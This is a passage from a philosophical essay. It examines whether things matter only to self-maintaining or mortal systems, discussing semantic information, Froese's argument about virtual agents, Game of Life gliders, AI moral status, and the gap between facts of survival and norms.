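Their example is a simulated agent in a row of five places. It starts at place 3, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows exactly where the food is, walks towards it and eats once it is within one place of the food. If it goes without food for too long, it enters a high-entropy "death" state, from which it almost never returns. Knowing which of the five places contains the food is worth log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can reach food at 2, 3 or 4 without moving, so it only needs to know whether the food is far to the left, close by or far to the right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits of information are correct but useless to the agent.

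This definition improves on saying that some information matters to a system and some does not, because it gives a test that one could run on a simulated organism, and in favourable cases on a real one. The test doesn't depend on how the organism came about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted this independence because they think a theory of meaning should apply to newly made protocells and synthetic organisms as well as to frogs. The definition also doesn't require the system to be alive.

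The result depends on where an investigator draws the line between the system and its surroundings, how long they wait, and which range of starting conditions they consider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could choose the division and timescale that give the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work. They also say that the scientist, not the system, supplies the measure of viability. This is awkward because they reject utility-based theories on the grounds that an outsider sets the goal. They defend their measure by arguing that almost any other goal requires continued existence, and that low entropy can be defined for anything from a rock to a galaxy.

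The defence shows that the measure isn't tailored to a particular system, but it doesn't show that low entropy is what is good for a system. A bacterium killed by freezing may well have lower entropy than a live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert grant that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for staying viable, and they discuss instead using the probability that the system is in a viable state. But to apply that measure, one must already know which states are viable, and nobody knows that for a real bacterium.

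Entropy is also defined over a range of possibilities, so the formulas describe a population of birds or bacteria, or one bird across many possible situations, rather than what happens to one bird on a particular occasion. This matters for their claim that the theory explains error. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, which fits the mutant that always swims away from food. But a frog that catches flies with most of its strikes has information of positive value even if it occasionally swallows a pellet, so by this criterion swallowing the pellet is not a mistake.

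## Does anything matter only to what can die?

A bacterium that fails to renew itself for long enough dies, and nothing brings it back. Accounts of self-maintenance need only the fact that it dies, but Jonas and Froese base their argument on the fact that its death is final. They hold that things matter only to a being that can die, and Froese concludes that nothing matters to a program.

In a 1992 essay on the burden and blessing of mortality, Jonas argued that because an organism has to keep acting to exist, the possibility of not existing is part of how it exists at every moment, and it has to affirm its own existence against this possibility. He then asked whether mortality might "perhaps" be the only "narrow gate" through which value could enter an indifferent universe.

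### Froese's argument

In 2017, Froese, in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, turned Jonas's question into an argument against computational theories of life and mind. It concerns virtual agents, which are simulated creatures that exist only in a computation. In steps, the argument is:

1. A virtual agent is nothing more than its formal organisation.
2. A computer can restore a formal organisation exactly after it has stopped running.
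3. So a virtual agent never ends irrevocably.
4. Things matter to an individual only if its existence can end irrevocably.
5. So nothing matters to a virtual agent.

Froese supports the first two steps with multiple realisability, which functionalists themselves insist on. If a virtual agent consists only of operations that are the same on any machine, it can be restarted unchanged after a shutdown. A real organism can't, because any description of its organisation leaves out the particular material thing that has that organisation.

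Froese added the fourth step to Jonas's argument. He saw that simulated creatures can fall apart too, so the possibility of disintegrating would not alone separate them from organisms. He therefore required that the loss be final. He offers mortality as the explanation for why living beings find themselves in a meaningful world, rather than deriving the requirement from anything more basic. The argument is valid, but a functionalist has no reason to accept the fourth step unless this explanation is better than its rivals.

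### Lost instances and exact copies

Froese was partly answering Gershenson's (2009) essay *What Does Artificial Life Tell Us About Death?*, which treated life as organisation. An animal put in a blender dies because its organisation is destroyed, even though all its molecules are still there. When a digital organism dies, the bits that encoded it in the computer's memory change, and Gershenson saw no difference in principle between the two cases. He noted that digital organisms are much easier to copy, and asked whether a living system that we could create again had really died. In the version that Froese quotes, he answers that it had, because that particular instance no longer exists even if somebody can make another.

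Froese agrees about organisms but denies that a virtual agent has a particular instance to lose. He thinks there is only one agent, defined by its logical form, which computers can realise any number of times. Stopping the program therefore doesn't affect the agent, just as closing a novel doesn't affect the story.

But "virtual agent" can mean either a program, which is an abstract set of states and rules, or one run of that program on one machine. The abstract program can't end, but it doesn't do anything either. It receives no input and takes no time. Computational functionalists ascribe minds to physical systems that perform computations, not to algorithms that nothing is running. A run is a physical event that starts at a certain time, uses electricity and stops. An identical run tomorrow is a different event, just as tomorrow's performance of a sonata is a different performance. So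 Froese's first step is true of programs but false of the runs that functionalism is about.

He could reply that the difference between two identical runs belongs to the hardware and has no effect on the computation. That is correct, but the same is true of organisms. Suppose that at noon a machine makes an exact molecular copy of a hungry cat. Nothing in either cat indicates which is the original, since each can sense and do whatever the other can. If the original dies at one o'clock, its life is over, even though the copy is still alive. So being a particular thing is enough to make the cat's death final, although it has no effect on what the cat does. It should then be enough to make the end of a run final. If it isn't enough, the cat's dinner stopped mattering to the cat as soon as the machine made a copy, which is very hard to believe.

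Enactivists look for norms that arise from what a system is, and the cat example also shows that finality is hard to reconcile with this aim. Whether a copy of the system exists in another building is not a fact about what the system is, so it seems strange for the system's norms to depend on it.

### A glider and three kinds of fragility

A defender of the life-based view could give up finality and rely on precariousness alone. It then matters whether a computed pattern can be precarious. Enactivists have studied this using the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. A square that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. All the squares update at the same time.

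A glider is a pattern of five squares that moves across the grid. In the table, letters label the columns from left to right and numbers label the rows from top to bottom.

| Step | Squares that are on | Just went off | Just came on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B1, C2, A3, B3, C3 | | |
| 1 | A2, C2, B3, C3, B4 | B1, A3 | A2, B4 |
| 2 | C2, A3, C3, B4, C4 | A2, B3 | A3, C4 |
| 3 | B2, C3, D3, B4, C4 | C2, A3 | B2, D3 |
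| 4 | C2, D3, B4, C4, D4 | B2, C3 | C2, D4 |

At the first step, B1 goes off because only one of its neighbours is on, and B4 comes on because three of its neighbours are. After four steps the original shape is back, one square further down and one to the right, and none of the original squares has stayed on throughout. The form persists while what it is made of changes, as Jonas said of organisms. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) points out that gliders also arise without a designer, from small random patterns.

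A glider is easy to destroy. If we switch off B3 at the start, A2 and B4 each have only two neighbours on, so they stay off. After one step, only C2 and B3 are on, and after two steps the grid is empty.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. In their view, each kind depends on which features of a system are hardwired from the outset and which emerge and therefore disintegrate without upkeep. On one reading of the three kinds, a system is systemically fragile if the whole can fall apart, as the glider does when B3 goes off. It is processually fragile if the processes that compose it would stop without one another. In the glider, A2 and B4 come on only because other squares in the pattern are on, and without A2 and B4 the next shape would not appear. A system is thermodynamically fragile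 if its parts run down unless energy or matter keeps flowing through them, as a bacterium's proteins do.

On this reading, the glider really has the first two kinds of fragility but only a model of the third. Squares with too few neighbours turn off, which resembles decay, but they do so because of a rule in the program, and the glider has no fuel to find or use up. A simple program that checks every square at every step uses about as much electricity on an empty grid as on one with a glider in it. The computer is exposed to heat and wear, but the glider does nothing to maintain it.

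Still, the processes that regenerate a glider also determine what destroys it. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, contrast this with most computer models of cells, in which the modeller declares that the cell dies when, say, its energy falls below a threshold. The researcher does have to say what counts as a glider, and they define it as its on squares plus the layer of off squares around them. They then work out which surroundings allow the next shape to form and which destroy it.

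More elaborate computed patterns also repair themselves. In a growing neural cellular automaton, each square follows a rule that a small neural network has learned, and together the squares grow into a shape and restore it after damage. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* reports that small changes keep running through the finished shape. When the experimenters suppressed these changes, the shape recovered less well from damage. The paper describes this as precarious self-maintenance, in Di Paolo's sense.

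If systemic and processual fragility were enough for mattering, something would matter to a glider, and computation could produce significance. An enactivist who wants to exclude gliders has to insist on thermodynamic fragility, which is a coherent position but needs an argument that energy makes the difference. It isn't enough to say that a bacterium maintains itself at every level while a glider is given its grid and rules, because a bacterium doesn't make its own atoms or the laws of chemistry. Both have something hardwired, and they differ in how much.

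Froese's argument needs endings to be irrevocable, and none of the three kinds of fragility makes them so. Anyone can switch the same five squares back on, and whether a bacterium's end is final depends on what people or machines could do afterwards, not on how fragile it was.

### Is the possibility of ending enough?

The claim that mattering comes from mortality can mean that the possibility of death is sufficient for mattering, that it is necessary, or that it explains how mattering first arose. Sufficiency is the easiest to reject. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) finds both precariousness and a tendency to form distinct individuals in hurricanes and sand dunes. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) says much the same about spots that form in some chemical mixtures and last only while fresh chemicals feed the reaction. Yet hardly anyone thinks that cold water is bad for a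 hurricane in the way it is bad for a shipwrecked sailor, even though each hurricane is unique and never comes back.

Most enactivists accept this and require more than that a thing can end. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) traces normativity to thermodynamic precariousness but keeps Bickhard's contrast between a candle flame and a bacterium that changes its behaviour to stay alive. *Pregnant Agencies* holds that organisms are precarious mainly because they have two conflicting needs, and less because they decay. An organism has to take in material from outside to produce itself, but it also has to stay distinct from its surroundings. Too much of either would destroy it, so it has to keep acting to balance them. Both accounts explain normativity mainly by how the organism acts in response to its precariousness.

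We can test both sufficiency and Froese's third step by considering a program with no backup. Suppose that a program has spent a year adjusting itself to readings from a sensor in a river. It runs on one machine, nobody has copied it or recorded the readings, and a flood destroys the machine. Nobody can restore the program, so its end is as final as any. If finality were enough to make things matter, things would have mattered to this program, and we could give any other program a stake in its own existence by deleting its backups, which is absurd.

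Froese can say that the program could still be restored in principle, since some string of bits would do it. But some arrangement of molecules would restore a dead cat too, and nobody knows how to find either. So either the cat's death isn't irrevocable, or only restoration that is possible in practice counts and some programs end irrevocably.

Even a backed-up agent can also face a final loss, in one sense. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls a simulated agent mortal if it can enter a state that it never leaves, whatever action it attempts. The experimenter may restart the simulation, but the agent can't. The paper borrows the phrase "being-towards-death" from Heidegger but explicitly disclaims any metaphysical use of it. Yet this may be the sense of finality that fits Froese's concern with a system's perspective. A swimmer whose heart has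 stopped can't restart it herself, whether or not a doctor is on the beach.

### Is it necessary?

A tardigrade, a moss-dwelling animal about a millimetre long or less, can dry out until its metabolism is barely detectable, then revive when rehydrated years later. McShaffrey and colleagues mention such dormant organisms as a reason why biologists find it hard to say when a cell has died. Froese can accept the example, because the dried tardigrade hasn't stopped irrevocably, so it isn't dead and can still die. But the case shows that an individual can survive a long gap in its self-maintenance if its structure remains intact. A paused program also keeps its structure, in the computer's memory. The remaining difference is that the tardigrade keeps the same matter, but it would be odd for a follower of Jonas to rely on this, since Jonas held that an organism's identity doesn't consist in its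 matter.

A being that can't die is a harder case for Froese. In the Greek myth, Prometheus is immortal, and every day an eagle tears out his liver, which grows back overnight. This is terrible for him even though he can't die and never loses his liver for good. Something would also go badly for an immortal who wanted to cross a river and never managed to, though he might mind less than Prometheus.

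One could object that we understand Prometheus only by giving him the pain of a mortal animal, and that pain exists because it helped mortal animals stay alive. That may well be true, but the origin of pain doesn't show that it would stop being bad for somebody who became immortal. Froese allows that a body that never aged or fell ill would still be mortal, since accidents could destroy it, so on his view the transhumanists he criticises would keep their meaningful lives. He adds that people without a sense of finitude would probably face serious existential problems, but this is a separate claim about human beings who think about death.

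The philosophical literature on death mostly concerns what death means for a being that knows it will die. Bowring's *Death and the Form of Life*, for example, compares Heidegger's view that death is a condition of living authentically with Sartre's view that death is external to life and irrelevant to it, because nobody lives through it. A bacterium doesn't know it will die, so even if Heidegger was right about people, his view would not explain how sugar comes to matter to a cell.

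The necessity claim is most defensible when weakened to the claim that things matter to a being only if they can go worse for it. Prometheus meets this condition. The weaker claim is hard to deny, but it no longer mentions death, and it doesn't specify what makes one outcome worse than another for a being. Chandaria and colleagues note that a system can have internal states that separate better situations from worse ones and shape its behaviour, without maintaining itself or being at any risk. A computational functionalist may already give such states some weight. A critic will reply, as with the freezer alarm, that labelling a state "worse" doesn't make anything worse for the system. This disagreement doesn't depend on whether the system could die.

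### Copying, resetting and caring

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) applies the argument to present-day AI. Belrose, who used to research the inner workings of AI systems, once assumed that a sufficiently advanced one could be a person. Belrose now thinks that no AI can be conscious or have moral status, because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly. Organisms cannot be paused or restored from a backup, and they accumulate and forget experiences in one direction only. Belrose grants that AI might outlast humanity by billions of years, but argues that value is more than survival, since rocks survive better than animals do.

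This argument differs from Froese's because it rests on the irreversibility of the whole course of a life, not just of its end. It avoids the problem of Prometheus, because his days don't come back either. But irreversibility, like mortality, isn't enough to make anything matter. Belrose writes that "We flow like rivers, while computers tick like clocks", but nothing matters to a river. That is why the essay also appeals to self-organisation and to having purposes of one's own, which support its conclusion more than irreversibility does.

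It is also unclear why the possibility of a reset would mean that a system has nothing at stake. Suppose that doctors could return a woman's brain and body to exactly the state they were in last Tuesday. She would lose everything she had learned and felt since then, so she would have good reason to fear the procedure. The mere existence of the technique would not make her life matter less to her. If a program has no interests, a reset takes nothing from it, but something other than the reset has to explain why it has none.

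Belrose also argues from history. A forged signature may look exactly like a real one, and only its past makes it a forgery, so a perfect imitation of a conscious being might likewise not be one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only present structure matters, and selected-effects theorists say something similar about Swampman. But copies of an AI have histories too. Two machines that start from the same file and deal with different people for a month end up in different states for different reasons. To exclude them, Belrose has to show that they have the wrong kind of history. Belrose's reason is that organisms develop by themselves, while people impose a design on a machine.

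Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, imagine having only enough power for either an AI that begs for its life or an incubator with a premature baby in it. They conclude that we may unplug the AI, and remark that an AI "cannot die and thus cannot care". They argue mainly that a subject must be distinct from the rest of the world, and that since every boundary decays, a thing can stay distinct only if it keeps producing its own boundary. An AI, they say, runs on parts that others made, and the only boundaries between it, its hardware and the power grid are those people choose to draw. They present the test as neutral about materials, so an artificial system could pass it, though they know of none that does.

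The remark about death adds little to this. The paper opens by saying that AI systems are physical and, like everything else, need energy to keep functioning, so they can cease to exist. If "cannot die" means only that they were never alive, the remark amounts to the claim that what isn't alive can't care, which the argument about boundaries was supposed to establish. Bekkers and Ciaunica also contrast an AI's code, which people can inspect completely, with the privacy of a real subject. Froese argued similarly that a complete model of an individual would leave it no existence of its own beyond what observers determine. But whether a bacterium needs sugar doesn't depend on what others can find out about it.

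They consider the objection that AI systems are also grown, because training shapes them gradually. They answer that training adjusts numbers to meet a goal somebody else set, while the hardware stays the same, whereas an embryo builds its own body. This difference is relevant, but it again concerns self-production, not mortality. They also consider the objection that we should treat AI as conscious to be on the safe side. They reply that the probability that it is conscious is close to zero, and that caring for it would take care away from living beings. This estimate depends on their metaphysics, in which experience is fundamental and a living body is how a subject appears from outside. They concede that observation alone can't decide between this metaphysics and its rivals, so they should be no more confident in the estimate than in the metaphysics.

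A functionalist can also accept that a subject has to be a distinct individual but deny that its individuality has to come from biology. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that what makes something a living individual might be described in terms of information. The question would then be whether an artificial system can be an individual in that sense. This is only a suggestion so far, and someone would have to specify what such an individual's boundary is and what maintains it. The glider is a very small example of how one might begin.

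### Mortality as the origin of mattering

The historical claim fits Jonas's image of a gate better than the other two, since a gate is something one passes through to enter. On this reading, value entered the world with beings that could die, and only their precarious existence could have started it. This implies nothing about what their descendants need, or what else might acquire value later. Flight began among animals that hatch from eggs, but bats fly and are born live. Similarly, the fact that something cannot die would not be a reason to conclude that it cannot care.

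Even the historical claim is uncertain. Everything to which anything uncontroversially matters is mortal and descends from mortal ancestors. But all these beings are also made of cells, regulate themselves, and learn or have ancestors that natural selection shaped. Because they all descend from a single ancient form of life, we have only one line of descent to study, and we can't tell which of these features brought mattering into the world and which merely accompanied it.

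## Are the conditions of survival norms or only facts?

Enactivists and their critics agree that a bacterium will die without sugar. Enactivists infer that sugar is good for the bacterium, and sometimes also that the bacterium does well or badly depending on whether it gets sugar. Critics reply that the bacterium only depends causally on sugar, and that no evaluative conclusion follows. Such dependence is common. Rust spreads only if the iron stays damp, and a rumour lasts only while people repeat it, but few would say that damp is good for rust or that a rumour ought to find new listeners.

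### From needing to ought

David Hume complained in 1740 that moralists move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The enactivist argument can involve two such steps, first from "the cell persists only if it takes in sugar" to "sugar is good for the cell", and then to "the cell ought to take in sugar". The second step is much harder to defend. Darkness is good for a burglar, but it doesn't follow that he ought to use it.

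Critics want enactivists to show that survival is good for the cell. If it is, we can easily conclude that what helps the cell survive is good for it too. Weber and Varela would say that the value of survival needs no separate proof, because a cell exists only through its own activity. But this shows only that the activity keeps the cell in existence, not that it happens for the sake of doing so.

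A defender can answer that being good for a simple organism is the same thing as contributing to its self-maintenance, just as being water is the same thing as being H₂O. The identity can't hold for every living thing. A ventilator may keep a dying man alive through another month of pain, and many people would say that this is bad for him. The identity might still hold for organisms that feel nothing, and Hume's objection doesn't rule that out.

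Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, deny that the conditions of survival are norms, because they think norms cannot rest on facts at all. On their view, saying that a bacterium is searching for sugar interprets its behaviour rather than describing it. They draw on Gilbert Ryle's point that a camera can't separately record the skill in a skilful performance, because the skill isn't an event, hidden or otherwise.

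This argument also counts against Heras-Escribano and colleagues' own view. They hold that norms originate in communities, through training, correction and sanctions, which are facts too. They can reply that such facts are conditions for speaking of norms and not the grounds of norms, but an enactivist can say the same about metabolism. Heras-Escribano and colleagues therefore need a more specific argument for favouring the community over the cell.

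### Room for error

*The only wrong cell is the dead one* argues that a norm can conflict with what someone is disposed to do. Its example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights up whenever he sees a cigarette. He stops when his doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a chronic respiratory disease. He still has the urge to smoke, but he now follows a norm against it. A bacterium, by contrast, has only its dispositions and nobody to correct it. If it dies, the paper argues, we can't tell whether its behaviour was at fault or its surroundings were too hostile. Its behaviour may fail to keep it alive without being incorrect.

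This draws on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds correctly up to 1,000, then gives 1,004 as the sum of 1,000 and 2 and insists that he is going on as before. His rule, like Kripke's quus, fits everything he has been taught. If his own interpretation settled what was right, he could never be wrong. Heras-Escribano and colleagues think sense-making has the same flaw. If an organism's own way of responding sets the standard for its responses, no response can violate it.

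But how a cell responds doesn't determine the temperature at which it bursts. Suppose a cell that bursts at 57 °C is at 50 °C and warming. If it is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, it will normally swim towards cooler water. If a faulty receptor sends it towards hotter water instead, it is already failing at 53 °C, though it is alive and could still turn back. So a cell can fail without dying, and how it responds can differ from what it needs. The 2015 paper gives Di Paolo's definition in full and mentions sickness, stress and fatigue as graded conditions, but its argument about private interpretations doesn't address a case like this.

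Adaptivity is less helpful in separating mistakes from bad luck. We could ask whether another available response would have saved the cell. If the whole pond boils, none would, so the cell's behaviour isn't to blame. But suppose cooler water nearly always lies deeper, and a cell dives just after a hot spring has opened below it. Staying near the surface would have saved it, yet diving seems unlucky rather than wrong. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with an undetectable allergy hasn't made a mistake. To call diving the right response, we need a standard for how the cell should respond in general. A history of selection might provide one, but the cell's present needs don't.

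Heras-Escribano and colleagues also require that a creature subject to norms be aware that it could go wrong, so they don't hold a two-year-old accountable for swearing. They allow that someone can follow norms alone after learning from others that what seems right may not be. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island, for example, provided that other people could in principle understand his practice. These requirements make sense for reasons that a person can weigh and answer for, but they are too strict for the other kinds of norm, since a liver can be defective without any community. The 2013 paper also accepts that a cell's behaviour is rich enough to count as goal-directed, and that having a goal brings conditions of success and failure. An enactivist who claims only that some things are good or bad for the cell needs little more than that.

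### Only something to avoid

Even so, the account so far gives a cell only things to avoid, such as hot water. Weber and Varela called the persistence of an organism's identity the "mother-value" from which its other values come. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, objects that this value counts against states that threaten persistence but ranks no viable state above another. A well-fed cat may sleep, watch birds or chase a piece of string, and by this standard it does equally well in each case. Barrett also questions whether an organism's precariousness shows that it positively values itself. Weber and Varela interpret self-maintenance as self-affirmation, but a system could maintain itself without affirming anything.

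Barrett doesn't think that adaptivity solves the problem. On his reading of Di Paolo, an adaptive system aims only to restore its identity, never to become a new version of itself. Since that identity is loosely defined, the restored system may be better organised than before, but such growth or invention would be accidental. He suspects that enactivists can't simply add a positive goal such as flourishing, because it would conflict with their principle that an organism's norms come from its own organisation.

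But some viable states leave an organism better prepared than others. A bacterium with three days' food in reserve will survive a two-day famine that would kill one with a single day's food. We can therefore rank viable states by how much trouble an organism in each could survive. This ranking gives strength and skill a positive value, and it may explain play as practice. But it depends on which troubles we include and how likely they are. It also doesn't explain why a cat enjoys playing with string, and it places a miserable person with a large store of food above a contented one with an ordinary store.

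Di Paolo and his colleagues suggest that one organism may contain several self-maintaining identities. A pianist's habit of playing, for example, fades without practice, so a week off may harm the habit without harming the body. But smoking is also a self-maintaining habit, and each cigarette that maintains Manolo's habit also damages his lungs. Recognizing more identities adds more things to avoid, but enactivists still have to explain which identity's needs count as Manolo's good.

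### Circles, arrows and the Sun

Heras-Escribano and colleagues allow that a bacterium has goals, but Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, question the enactivist reasons for ascribing them. They contrast two attitudes to life. A strict naturalist assumes that organisms, like everything else in nature, have no purposes and that nothing is good or bad for them. Jonas and his successors, whose attitude Villalobos and Ward call "existentialist", begin from human experience. They argue that we know from our own lives what it is to act for a purpose, and that since other organisms are alive as we are, we have no reason to assume that they lack purposes.

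It is weak as an argument from analogy, because our own case doesn't show which of our traits gives rise to purpose. We are alive, as bacteria are, but we also have nervous systems, which only animals have, and speech, which only people have.

Enactivists also argue from how organisms work, an argument Villalobos and Ward take from Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007). What a bacterium senses affects how it swims, which in turn affects what it senses. Thompson holds that this closed loop gives the bacterium a perspective from which sugar counts as food. Maturana described the same loop without finding any purpose in it. He also saw nothing special in being determined by one's own structure, since even a tape recorder's structure determines what it does once someone presses a button.

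Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana. They argue that a circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or direction. The pond is one link in the loop between sensing and moving, and nothing in the loop directs the other links towards it. The bacterium's selective responses are not enough for purpose either. A candle flame uses oxygen but not argon, and hot water takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. If the closed loop and selectivity produce purpose only in combination, enactivists still have to explain why.

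They can reply that the links in the loop aren't equal. The bacterium falls apart without sugar, but the pond is still a pond without the bacterium. The bacterium also makes the membrane that separates it from the pond. These differences give a reason to single out the bacterium as the thing the loop maintains. This reply goes beyond the sensing and moving that Villalobos and Ward discuss, and they allow that the existentialist attitude may have other support. But one-sided dependence isn't purpose either, since a puddle depends in the same way on a hollow in the road.

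Abramova and Villalobos (2015), in *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, use Ashby's idea of stability to explain why organisms look so purposeful. A pendulum returns to the centre whichever way someone pushes it, as if it were seeking the centre. A thermostat uses feedback to return a room to a set temperature, and a greenhouse may regulate three or four conditions separately. An animal regulates many conditions that affect one another, and some of its feedback mechanisms act on others. When its water level falls too low, for example, these mechanisms keep changing its behaviour until the level recovers, and an observer sees the animal get up, walk to the kitchen and drink.

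Organisms also differ from thermostats in that they disintegrate without a flow of matter and energy. Abramova and Villalobos know of nothing else in nature that combines this dependence with such complex stability. They think the combination makes it understandable to ascribe purpose to organisms, but no more correct than believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. In their view, an organism follows its course the way a boat without rudder or oars drifts with the wind and waves.

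The comparison with the Sun assumes what it should prove. The modern explanation of sunrise contradicts the old one, because if the Earth's rotation produces the effect, the Sun need not circle us. But physicists explained how water boils without showing that it only seems to boil. Similarly, an explanation of an animal's feedback mechanisms doesn't contradict the claim that the animal is looking for water, unless looking for water requires something besides physical causes.

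Another difficulty is that if purposes exist only because observers ascribe them, the observers must already be able to direct their attention to an organism and say something about it. Abramova and Villalobos answer that directedness belongs to language, which develops from repeated interactions between agents, but they only sketch how this happens.

Their series of examples is a harder problem for enactivists than the astronomy. It starts with a pendulum and, through small additions, ends with a thirsty animal. Anyone who thinks that goals begin with life has to say which addition introduces them, and why.

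### Flames and hurricanes

Bickhard accepts that a flame's heat has a function for the flame, but many defenders of the life-based view want to deny that flames have norms. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* offers one reason to deny it, which is that flames appear spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from the reproduction of an earlier one. This is true of the organisms we know, but if norms required such an origin, the first cell would have had none, and neither would any cell that chemists might assemble from scratch. The requirement would also remove the life-based view's main advantage over selected-effects theories, which is that an organism's norms don't depend on its ancestors.

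The requirement that different parts do different jobs, which Mossio and his colleagues added, excludes the candle flame more naturally. It is less successful at excluding hurricanes. Moist air rises in a ring of cloud around the eye and spreads out at the top, and the low pressure this leaves at the centre draws in more moist air from over the sea. These parts differ, and each helps maintain the others. The low pressure also directs the air around it, which counts against the possible objection that these parts are only patterns in the flow of air and not structures that direct it.

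Adaptivity draws a clearer line, since a hurricane that passes over cold water weakens and does nothing to turn back. A slow one may even weaken itself by stirring up cold water from below. Fires are harder to classify. When a fire in a closed room uses up most of the oxygen, the flames die down, and it may smoulder for hours until someone opens the door. Burning more slowly makes it last longer. However, Di Paolo requires a system to distinguish approaching the limit of what it can survive from moving away from it. The fire responds only to how much oxygen there is, not to whether the amount is rising or falling, so on a strict reading it isn't adaptive.

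But even a cell that isn't adaptive seems worse off near the limit of what it can survive. If the cell is worse off because it is close to its end, then a flame short of oxygen is worse off too. To avoid this result, enactivists have to find something else that makes a condition bad.

### The salmon's last journey

Survival also seems to be the wrong standard for some living things. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters its home river, may swim hundreds of kilometres upstream, spawns and dies. By the standard of self-maintenance, its own behaviour makes it do worse and worse. Selected-effects theorists easily explain this behaviour by its ancestors' success in reproducing. Heras-Escribano and colleagues make the point about adaptation in general. They say that self-maintenance may explain how an organism remains stable, but only natural selection explains why it has its traits, so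 enactivism needs evolutionary biology too.

Defenders of the organisational account explain reproduction by appealing to a larger system, and this approach works well for honeybees. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting tears out, and most workers never have offspring. But the colony feeds its members, replaces them and regulates the nest's temperature, so we can reasonably say that it maintains itself and that her sting serves it. A line of salmon, parents and offspring together, is much less like an individual. Once the parents are dead and the eggs are in the gravel, nothing regulates the line as a whole, and it is hard to see what could be good or bad for the line.

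An enactivist could instead accept that spawning is bad for the salmon, even though its organs perform their functions. This is consistent, and selected-effects theorists can't easily object, since their theory also allows functions that harm the animal.

Behavior that doesn't help an organism survive is a problem for the claim that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself going. A salmon leaps up waterfalls to reach the place where it will die. Either reaching that place doesn't matter to the salmon, or something can matter to it without helping it survive. We may not know which is true of a fish, but there is little doubt that things can matter to people without helping them survive, since parents run into burning houses to save their children.

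### Why be an organism?

Some moral philosophers, known as constitutivists, try to derive norms for people from what it takes to be an agent. Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, and David Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility. If such an aim is part of being an agent, they argue, nobody who acts can escape the norms that come with it.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, replies by inventing the "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim in question. When someone tells him that he isn't really acting, he says he is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Enoch compares agency with chess. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave. The aim of chess gives a person a reason to advance the rook only if she has a reason to play, and chess can't supply that reason. Enoch concludes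 that agency can't supply a reason to be an agent either.

Enoch and the critics discussed here were writing about agents, not bacteria, but enactivists face a similar question. Suppose a thing is an organism only while it maintains itself. A cell that stops maintaining itself is then no longer an organism, just as someone who stops trying to checkmate her opponent is no longer playing chess. It doesn't follow that the cell has failed to do anything it ought to have done. We could call a cell that stops maintaining itself a "shmorganism" and ask what is wrong with being one.

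Constitutivists have a reply that enactivists can't use. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from chess. A player can step outside the game to decide whether to continue, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent, or decides anything at all, is already exercising agency. This reply doesn't cover bacteria, which never ask for reasons. Ferrero restricts the argument to rational agents and grants that human animals need not be agents at all.

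In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) denies that agency is inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. He defends constitutivism by arguing that the question of what our reasons are makes sense only from an agent's point of view. He also observes that the norms of agency can recommend ending one's agency, as when a soldier jumps on a grenade to save his comrades. A norm that consists only in continuing to exist could never recommend this, so the soldier presents the same difficulty for it as the salmon.

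Another defence of constitutivism suits enactivists better. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, sugar might be good for a bacterium even if the bacterium has no reason to exist. We can say that warm, slightly salty water is good for the bacterium that causes cholera without thinking that the bacterium ought to have it or that anyone should provide it.

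### Good for it, but not an obligation

Some defenders of survival-based norms don't need to claim that a system ought to survive. Bickhard can say that heat serves a function for a flame without supposing that the flame ought to burn. Barandiaran and Egbert's normative field measures how much more food would save a declining cell, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply that food.

This modest notion of "good for" still makes sense of saying that drought is bad for a plant. It also allows for degrees, since one plant may be closer to dying than another. The plant's good, in this sense, doesn't depend on designers, observers or ancestors. A freezer alarm doesn't maintain itself, so thawing food isn't bad for the alarm in this sense, whatever its internal states are about. The plant doesn't have to care about anything or be capable of mistakes for drought to be bad for it.

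A critic who insists on the gap between fact and value can accept all this by treating "good for" as another name for "helps to keep going". The disagreement would then be only partly about words, because enactivists wanted to explain how things matter to a system from its own perspective. Their explanation requires a plant's good to be a simpler case of what a poisoned hiker loses, and helping to keep something going doesn't seem to be enough for that. Oxygen keeps a flame going, yet hardly anyone thinks blowing out a candle harms the flame. Enactivists must either accept that a flame has a small stake in burning or show that organisms do something with their conditions of survival that flames don't.

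## Do an organism's norms guide what it does?

A flame and a bacterium both have conditions of survival, but only the bacterium seems to act on them. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings wrote in 1906 that single-celled organisms leave hot water and harmful chemicals and move to places with oxygen or food. If this behavior separates organisms from flames, enactivists have to explain how a condition of survival can affect what a cell does.

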